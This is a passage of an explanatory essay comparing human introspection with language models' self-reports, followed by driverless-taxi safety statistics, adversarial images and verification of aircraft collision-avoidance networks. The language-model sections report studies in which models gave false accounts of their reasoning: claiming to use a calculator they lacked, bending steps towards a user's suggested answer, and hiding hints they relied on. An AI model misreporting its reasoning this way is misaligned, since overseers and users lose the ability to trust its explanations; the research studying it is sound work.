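A person's choices can contradict their account of how they chose. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for quiet, and home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for quiet. Someone who weights size at 0.8 and quiet at 0.2 values A at 0.76 and B at 0.58, so they choose A. Someone who weights both at 0.5 values A at 0.55 and B at 0.70, so they choose B. A person who chooses A but claims to care equally about size and quiet is therefore probably wrong. One choice could be a slip, but with 100 choices a computer can estimate the weights that best fit what the person chose.

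For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the weights that person reported and the weights that fitted their choices. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which made accuracy easier because they only had to name it. But when the researchers excluded everyone who had relied on a single attribute, the averages fell only a little, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

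People were worse at describing the method they had used to choose, such as picking the option that was best on one decisive attribute. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the whole method, while guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for correct reports. They showed each participant's choices to a stranger, who earned more money for working out the weights correctly. The strangers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So participants seem to have known something about their own choices that an observer could not infer, although they might have drawn on memories of past decisions as well as introspection.

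When the researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, the scientists guessed a much lower correlation, 0.44 on average. Only three of them guessed as high as 0.80.

People in the experiment had several advantages. They saw every attribute listed in a table, were told beforehand to pay attention to how they were choosing, and made the same kind of choice 100 times. The shoppers had no such table, and even if they had, it would not have listed position. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful did no better than the rest, so an investigator couldn't use those ratings to identify whose explanations were reliable.

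*People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people invent reasons mainly when they had little to go on in making a decision, which could reconcile the two sets of findings. Someone comparing two unfamiliar faces for a few seconds may have had no definite reason for their choice, and identical stockings give no reason to prefer one pair. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, add that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes involved in perception and motor learning. A driver could probably say why they chose the motorway over the coast road, but might give a poor account of how they judged a gap in traffic.

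### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can compare a language model's self-report with a partial record of its computation, which nobody has for a person. In 2025, Anthropic published such a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. Anthropic introduced the study with a comparison to humans, from which it concluded that there are limits to what anyone can learn by talking to a model.

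The researchers extracted features from the model's activity using a relative of the sparse autoencoder, then traced which features affected which others for a single input. They tested such traces by suppressing or strengthening features and checking whether the output changed as expected from the trace. For the input 36 + 59, the trace showed two parallel paths.

1. Along one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size, near 36 and near 60, activated features for a total of about 92.
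2. Along the other path, a feature responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. It supported totals ending in 5.
3. Later features combined the two results. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and this was the model's answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but the trace shows a different method.

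The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition from different material. Training adjusted its weights until it predicted correct totals, by whatever method worked. Its training text also contained many people's explanations of how to add, which describe carrying the one. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the model's own method. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of human self-reports, in which a person gives an explanation that anyone might have given.

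People would probably do better on this test. Morris and colleagues cite the steps of mental arithmetic as something people can report, and an adult who worked out 36 + 60 and subtracted 1 could say so, but could not say how they retrieved 6 + 9 = 15 from memory. Nisbett and Wilson quote a similar example from the psychologist George Miller, in which a person asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name can say only that it just came to them. The model's feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is rather like one of these remembered facts.

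The trace covers one model and one kind of problem, and features found this way capture only part of what a model does. The researchers may have missed other paths, though it would be surprising if any of them used the method of carrying the one.

### When the working comes before the answer

The model had given the sum at once and explained it afterwards. Many language models now write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It might reflect how the model reached its answer more faithfully than a later explanation would, because the model can use what it has written, as a person does when multiplying long numbers on paper.

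The steps a language model writes out sometimes match how it reached its answer. Anthropic researchers observed Claude 3.5 Haiku computing the square root of 64 as a step towards the square root of 0.64. But when the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. When the user suggested an answer to another such calculation, the model adjusted its intermediate steps to lead to that answer.

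*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes ways to detect unfaithful reasoning without looking inside the model. One is to ask two questions that can't both be answered yes. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments did not determine the answer. In the paper's tests, models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

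Another test closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it.

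### Newer results, and how much depends on the judge

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated this kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the answer in a written hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

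Young also used a different method of judging, in which a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and three language models voted on the cases where it found none. The two methods often disagreed.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and vote |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
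| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods can disagree. The phrase search counts any chain of thought that mentions what the professor believes, even if it then argues for the answer on other grounds. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the model's reasoning depended on the hint. Neither method is clearly right, since a reader who sees the professor mentioned at least learns that the hint was present. Young had no human judgements to check either method against.

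Two other features of the experiment make the percentages uncertain. A model that was unsure of its answer might have switched for a reason unrelated to the hint. If it then chose at random among the three other options, it would have picked the hinted answer about a third of the time, and Young counts these cases as influenced by the hint. Also, the three voting models read only the first 4,000 characters of a chain of thought, about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model with the longest chains of thought had a median length of 3,818 tokens, so some acknowledgements may have come after the part that the voting models read.

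DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost double the 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges may have applied different standards. The newer figures show that the low rates for the two models in the earlier study do not hold for every model or every way of asking, but given these possible differences, they are not evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025.

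A simple keyword search found words associated with the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who read only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

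### Are models more candid than shoppers?

None of the 52 shoppers mentioned the position of the stockings, while Young's models acknowledged most of the hints. This does not show that the models are more candid than people. A hint such as "the expected answer is C" is stated in the text and is an obvious reason to answer C. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people would also have mentioned a cue like that. A fair comparison would give people the same questions and hints, which Young did not do.

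One of Young's six hints was more like the position of the stockings, because it added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list of options. It seldom changed a model's answer, and Young left it out of his comparison of hint types because there were only 186 cases.

The hint about an earlier conversation is a little like choice blindness, because the researcher gives the model a false account of its own choice. Models switched to the answer they had supposedly given before in about 11% of trials, and acknowledged this in only about a third of those cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Johansson's participants accepted most of the swaps, but they were holding a photograph that appeared to prove what they had chosen. The models were answering the question from scratch, so the two rates measure different things.

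### What models can report about themselves

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, including Morris, ran a test on language models similar to Morris's study of people. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, so one character might want high ceilings and another low ones. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights in the training examples.

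After training, the models made new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and about zero, so common sense about what buyers want does not explain the result.

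The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This training also made the models better at describing preferences they had not acquired in the experiment.

These much lower figures can't be compared directly with the 0.80 and 0.86 for people choosing homes. Morris and colleagues calculated those separately for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the characters and attributes. When Morris and colleagues pooled their participants, the strength of the relationship was 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films, on a scale much like a correlation. By this rougher comparison, GPT-4o did about as well as people choosing films and somewhat worse than people choosing homes.

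It is not clear that the models were introspecting. They reported the weights without access to their earlier choices, so they could not have inferred the weights by rereading those choices. But training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes without introspecting. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic on the question. The distinction may not matter much to an engineer who only wants accurate reports, but a model that describes itself from general knowledge will be wrong when it does something unusual.

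Some researchers have tried to rule out that kind of knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which a model trained to predict its own answers predicted them better than other models could. This resembles the comparison between people and observers. But in a 2025 study, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage. They asked models which sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

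### Planting a thought

In 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested introspection by changing a model's internal activity and asking whether it noticed. To find the activity that represents a concept such as text in capital letters, he recorded the model's activity on a message in capitals and on the same message in ordinary type, and subtracted one from the other:

$$v = h_{\text{capitals}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}$$

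He then added a multiple of *v* to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A correct report could not come from rereading the conversation, because the text had not changed.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the right injection strength. Weaker injections went undetected, and stronger ones made the model's output confused. Without an injection, the model almost never reported one.

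The injection might simply make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no such effect in the models he tested. An independent test on a smaller open-weight model did find the same effect. Lindsey's result may still hold for larger models, but outside researchers cannot check it directly because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

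Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles choice blindness experiments. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the point where the word appeared, the model often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it.

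So the model seems to have compared the word with some record of its earlier activity, which Lindsey had falsified. Johansson's participants could have compared the photograph with their memory of the face they had chosen, but mostly did not. This comparison favours the model, although a word that makes no sense in a conversation is easier to recognise as not one's own choice than a face nearly as attractive as the one chosen.

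### Checking an explanation from outside

Experiments show that people and language models can both give fluent explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. The explanations themselves contain no reliable sign of this, and investigators have different ways of checking them in people and in models.

An investigator can ask a model the same question with and without a suspected influence, as Young did with the hint, and identify which individual answers changed. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups, because a shopper who has already picked the right-hand stockings can't choose again as though for the first time. An investigator with access to a model's weights can also trace part of its computation, as in the example of adding 36 and 59.

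An investigator studying a person has to rely on other evidence. Morris and colleagues used 100 similar choices per participant, but few people leave such a tidy record of their decisions at work. An employer could apply Norvig's proposal to a manager by comparing the manager's stated reasons for hiring with the applications the manager accepted and rejected. This can reveal a pattern, but it will rarely establish why the manager rejected a particular applicant.

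Rerunning a model is therefore a better check than any available for a person's past decision, provided the investigator knows what to remove. Young knew which hints to look for because he had written them. In ordinary use, the influence might be a phrase in a long document or the order of a list, and someone would have to suspect it before testing it, just as Pomerleau had to suspect that grass mattered.

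## Licensed drivers and driverless taxis

Learner drivers don't have to explain how they see a pedestrian. They couldn't, and even a confident answer would be weak evidence of how they do it. In Britain, an examiner checks that a learner can read a number plate from 20 metres away and sits beside her for about 40 minutes while she drives. If she passes, she may drive for decades. If people accept a driver whose thinking they can't inspect after such a short test, it can look unfair to ask more of a neural network.

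### Why a short test is enough

The test provides almost no direct evidence of how often the learner will crash. In 2013 there were about 77 reported injuries for every 100 million miles Americans drove. At that rate, the chance of an injury during a ten-mile test is about one in 130,000. A driver ten times as dangerous as average would still nearly always finish the test without hurting anybody.

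A driving test is informative because the examiner already knows a lot about the learner. She sees the way other people see, so if she brakes for a woman in a red coat, she will brake for a man in a grey one. She has spent at least seventeen years learning how children, dogs and deep water behave. She also has a reason to drive safely, since a crash could kill her. The examiner only has to check what varies between learners, such as whether they can control the car, know the rules and look in their mirrors.

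Examiners and lawmakers also know how drivers fail. They get tired, drink, look at their phones and show off to their friends. A learner trying to pass will do none of this during the test, so other rules cover it, such as limits on alcohol and on lorry drivers' hours. If she causes a crash later, she may face higher insurance premiums, a ban or prison. New drivers still crash more often than experienced ones, but they crash in familiar ways.

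So the human comparison leaves out the track record of other human drivers. Nobody can say how this learner's brain picks out a pedestrian, but people with brains like hers have driven billions of miles. A network that drove equally well for the same 40 minutes would give the examiner much less evidence, because she could not assume that it would also handle situations the test didn't cover.

### What replaces it for a network

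Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars combine neural networks with other software, maps, cameras, radar and laser sensors. Before releasing new software, Waymo prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also compares how well the software avoids collisions with how well a model of a sober human driver, with their eyes on the danger, would avoid them. This process covers some of what a driving examiner takes for granted in a human, but Waymo chooses the tests and decides whether its cars have passed.

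Penalties also work differently for driverless cars. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) noted that driverless cars in California had been going unpenalized for traffic offences that a human driver would be held responsible for, though this was about to change. A fine can influence the company, but the software will not drive more carefully out of fear of one.

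The public evidence on driverless taxis is therefore mostly their driving record. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, which can investigate defects and oversees recalls. The taxis must drive many miles before their record can replace what an examiner already knows about people, and a very large number of miles before it can show how often they are involved in fatal crashes.

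### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They used the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Call the death rate per mile *r* and the distance *n*. If deaths occur independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of driving the whole distance without one is

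$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}$$

Suppose the cars were exactly as deadly as people. For a record without deaths to count as good evidence against this, such a record would have to be unlikely. The usual standard of 95% confidence allows a 5% chance, or one in twenty:

$$e^{-rn} = \frac{1}{20} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

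A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Injuries are more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives only 3.9 million miles.

If deaths occurred during the fatality test, the cars would need to drive farther to meet the same standard, about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

It takes far longer to show a modest improvement. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over *m* hundred million miles, they would cause 0.218*m* fewer deaths than human drivers on average. Chance moves their own total up or down by about $\sqrt{0.872m}$. For 95% confidence, the gap has to be about 1.645 times that size:

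$$0.218m = 1.645\sqrt{0.872m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 50$$

That is 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites this figure along with estimates of 5 billion from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, each for a different degree of improvement. It criticizes all three for relying on the normal distribution (bell curve), which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For example, the same formula gives 78 million miles for cars that are 80% safer, but human drivers would cover that distance without a death about 43% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the cars are safer.

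The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A person's eyesight and reflexes change slowly, while a company can replace a driverless taxi's software overnight. Miles driven on the old release would not reveal a fault introduced by the new one.

### What Waymo reports

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and fewer in Austin and Atlanta. This is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the cars did not cover it without a death. *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo was probably not at fault, but the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that someone else caused.

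Waymo's page reports fatal crashes only in a combined total with serious-injury crashes. It reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. A count as small as 3 can vary a lot by chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, assuming the estimate for human drivers is right.

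Crashes with any reported injury are common enough to compare by type.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
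| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Crashes of all types combined fell by 82%. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because a carefully driven car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method its researchers developed in peer-reviewed papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers the first 56.7 million miles. The human figures come from police records for the counties where the cars operate and exclude freeways. Waymo raises the human injury rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which are often dense and dangerous.

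### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors. Sixty-four Waymo crashes met that test in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

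Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had driven very little there. The study found only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was much better or much worse than human drivers.

The two analyses disagree most about human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo puts their rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9, though the same adjustment accounts for nearly the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The rest of the San Francisco gap presumably reflects where the cars drive, since Waymo's figure gives extra weight to the city's busiest streets, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a whole urban area. Dense streets are more dangerous, so some adjustment for location is fair.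 If 1.9 were the right figure for San Francisco, the cars would still look much safer than people, but Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would drop from 82% to about 71%.

Other doubts are harder to settle. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes people would report. They also relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates this way. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, in effect called the results encouraging but warned that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

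The outside study found no fatal crashes. But human drivers in those areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have about one in 50 million miles, and about a third of the time they would have none over that distance.

The average crash rates for human drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that comparing the cars with these averages measures them against how people actually drive, and that a lower crash rate does not by itself make the cars "safe". A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver would want a different comparison, but no public records of taxi drivers' crashes and miles would allow it.

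Waymo has compared its car with a better driver in at least one case. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) gives the company's account that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, while a human driver would have hit the child at 14. That last figure comes from Waymo's own analysis, and nobody can check it by repeating the incident with a human driver.

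### School buses, floods and roadworks

Despite their low crash rate, Waymo's driverless taxis had a series of failures that their crash record did not predict. CBS News reports that all fifty US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In September 2025, Waymos began stopping for such buses and then driving on too soon.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes how this happened. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour differently. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way, and the older feature then made it move. Each part may have seemed sensible on its own, but together they sent cars past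 children getting on and off buses.

Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its first investigation on 17 October, according to its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month and finished updating the cars on 17 November. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so these incidents had not added to its crash rate.

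The update did not end the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA later began examining whether it had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. In one of the Austin cases, a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

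One of the later cases complicates any simple contrast between people and machines. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, all with human drivers, also passed the bus while it was loading.

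Two more recalls followed in 2026. After a Waymo entered a flooded road in San Antonio, the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA says Waymo had limited where the cars could go in bad weather while it worked on a full remedy. The other recall covered cars that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA says Waymo restricted freeway driving as a stopgap. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its published crash reductions could not have measured this danger.

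An engineer listing a taxi's likely hazards in advance would probably have named floods, roadworks and school buses, and Waymo had plainly thought about buses. People failed to foresee how a particular software release would handle them. Much the same happened with ALVINN, the steering network that swerved at a bridge, but Waymo's software was running in thousands of cars. A human driver who misreads a school bus is only one driver, whereas a fault in a release may cause every car running it to make the same mistake, although the company can also correct them all within two weeks.

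The opacity argument's second premise is that nobody can foresee an opaque system's failures. The crash data weaken this premise as it applies to how often the system will fail, because analysts can estimate the rate, at least for injuries, without examining the software. The recalls support the premise as it applies to the situations in which the system will fail, but they are weaker evidence that opacity was to blame. Waymo could explain the school-bus fault in a paragraph because the car's software has separate parts whose outputs engineers can read, and NHTSA did not say in its notice whether a neural network made the faulty predictions. Complicated software that people wrote line by line can also fail in this way.

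NHTSA has let Waymo's cars keep running while it investigates and Waymo repairs them. Regulators have therefore not held these cars to the third premise, that a safety-critical part must have foreseeable failures. Aviation regulators require more before a system flies, as the example of aircraft collision avoidance will show.

### Mistakes a person would not make

The examiner's most useful assumption was that the learner sees the way other people do. Researchers have tested whether image networks see that way too, mostly using programs that label photographs.

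In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that a person would not notice. The method uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights alone. Each change is tiny, but there are a great many of them. Suppose a unit adds up 150,000 pixel values with weights that average 0.01 in size (an invented figure), and someone shifts every pixel by 0.004, about one step of brightness in 256, in whichever direction raises the total. The total rises by

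$$150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.004 = 6$$

which could easily be enough to turn one label into another. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so this is unlikely to happen by accident. It matters mainly when somebody is trying to fool the network. A taxi that also uses radar, lasers and maps is probably harder to fool than a program with one photograph, but an ordinary driving test would not reveal the weakness at all.

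The changes that fool neural networks can also influence people. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool several networks at once, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. In a 2023 study with no time limit, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither showed one. People chose the version altered to make a network label it a cat slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Human vision therefore shares some of this sensitivity, but changes that can reverse a network's answer have only a slight effect on people's.

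Networks can also rely on different properties of ordinary images than people do. In a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people identified a picture by either its shape or its texture, they chose shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22% of the time. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on pictures with scrambled textures, and it chose shape about 81% of the time. The original network's reliance on texture therefore came largely from its training images, much as ALVINN's reliance on grass did.

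Tom Burgert and colleagues disputed what this test measures in 2025, arguing that forcing a choice between two cues does not show how much a network depends on either. When they removed one kind of cue at a time, they found that such networks relied mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and less on texture than Geirhos's results suggest. Such a network would still recognize a cat differently from a person, who takes in the whole animal.

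### Do they miss the same images?

Two drivers can have the same number of accidents and still find different things difficult. In 2020, Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann used a measure called error consistency to compare which images people and networks find difficult. It shows how much more often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image than would be expected from their accuracy alone.

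If one observer is right with probability $p_1$ and the other with probability $p_2$, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in this sense on a share

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

of the images. If the share on which they really agree is $c_{\text{obs}}$, their error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each label 80% of the images correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the images and both be wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. In that case κ is 0, and knowing which images the person finds hard would not help predict the network's mistakes. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5, and if they miss exactly the same images, it is 1.

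Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that networks agreed with people only slightly more than chance would predict, while people agreed with one another considerably more. Networks with quite different designs also agreed closely with one another. A second network can therefore be a poor backup, because it may miss the same pedestrian as the first. An attentive person would be a more independent check.

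Larger models have closed part of the gap. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, such as sketches and blurred photographs. The best models, which had been trained on far more pictures than the standard ones, matched or exceeded human accuracy on most sets. Their errors had also become more like people's, though a substantial difference remained. In 2023 a very large model from Google classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, close to the human figure of 96%. Priyank Jaini and colleagues then turned an image generator into a classifier by checking which label best helped it to reconstruct a picture. It classified images by shape 99% of the time, and its errors matched people's better than those of earlier models.

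Progress on deliberate alterations has been slower. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network to resist them, using a standard set of very small pictures, and it still labelled only about 74% of the altered pictures correctly. People labelled about 90% correctly, and missed some of the rest because the pictures no longer clearly showed the original object.

These results come from single photographs, so they can't be turned into a crash rate for a car that watches a pedestrian for several seconds with several kinds of sensor. The examiner can predict a learner's mistakes partly by thinking of her own, but with κ near zero that method fails for a network. This gives some support to the second premise of the opacity argument, since one easy way of foreseeing failures is missing. It also limits the human comparison, because a person and a network may be equally unable to explain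 what they see, but the examiner has a good idea of what the person will miss. Her guesses are somewhat better for the newer models, though someone has to measure the agreement for each model before relying on it.

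## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a network will do

For some small networks, a computer program can prove mathematically that a stated property holds for every possible input. Engineers call this formal verification. It covers situations that never come up in road tests, and it doesn't rely on an examiner predicting the network's mistakes from her own. The standard example is a set of networks that researchers trained for ACAS Xu, an experimental system for keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft.

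### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the "intruder", and picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) lists seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

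In the original design, the advice comes from a table. A program divides each input into steps, which gives 120 million situations, and scores each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the nearest situation and picks the advisory with the best score. The table holds 600 million scores and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the researchers reduced it by a factor of 180. A modern computer could store that easily, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The researchers wanted something under 120 megabytes that would run on older equipment.

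They trained a network to reproduce the table. It had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's space, but it was 50 times slower than looking up the answer in the table. They then split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of separation. Each had about 11,000 weights, and only one had to run in any situation, so the system became slightly faster than the table.

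Small errors in the scores could change the network's advice, because the best and second-best advisories often had almost the same score. With ordinary training, the network gave the same turning advice as the table in only 72 to 74% of cases. Agreement rose to between 90 and 94% when the researchers penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory scored best.

The first set of 45 networks also did worse than the table in simulated flights, with 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47. The researchers plotted the networks' scores beside the table's and saw that the networks could not reproduce a sharp jump in one of the scores. They removed the jump from the training data and added it back afterwards with an ordinary formula. After one more change to the training, the rate fell to 1.45. The researchers found and repaired the fault by comparing outputs,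 without working out what any weight meant.

These figures come from 10 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so the networks could still give bad advice in situations that fall between the simulated ones.

### A network small enough to check by hand

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to search those gaps. Each hidden unit in these networks passes on a positive total and turns a negative one into zero, so it is either on or off. Once the set of units that are on is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations.

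An invented network with one input and two hidden units shows how this works. The input *x* is the distance to an intruder in kilometres, and the drone uses the network only for distances from 0 to 2. The hidden units and the output are

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x - 1.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 1.5 - x), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 0.5$$

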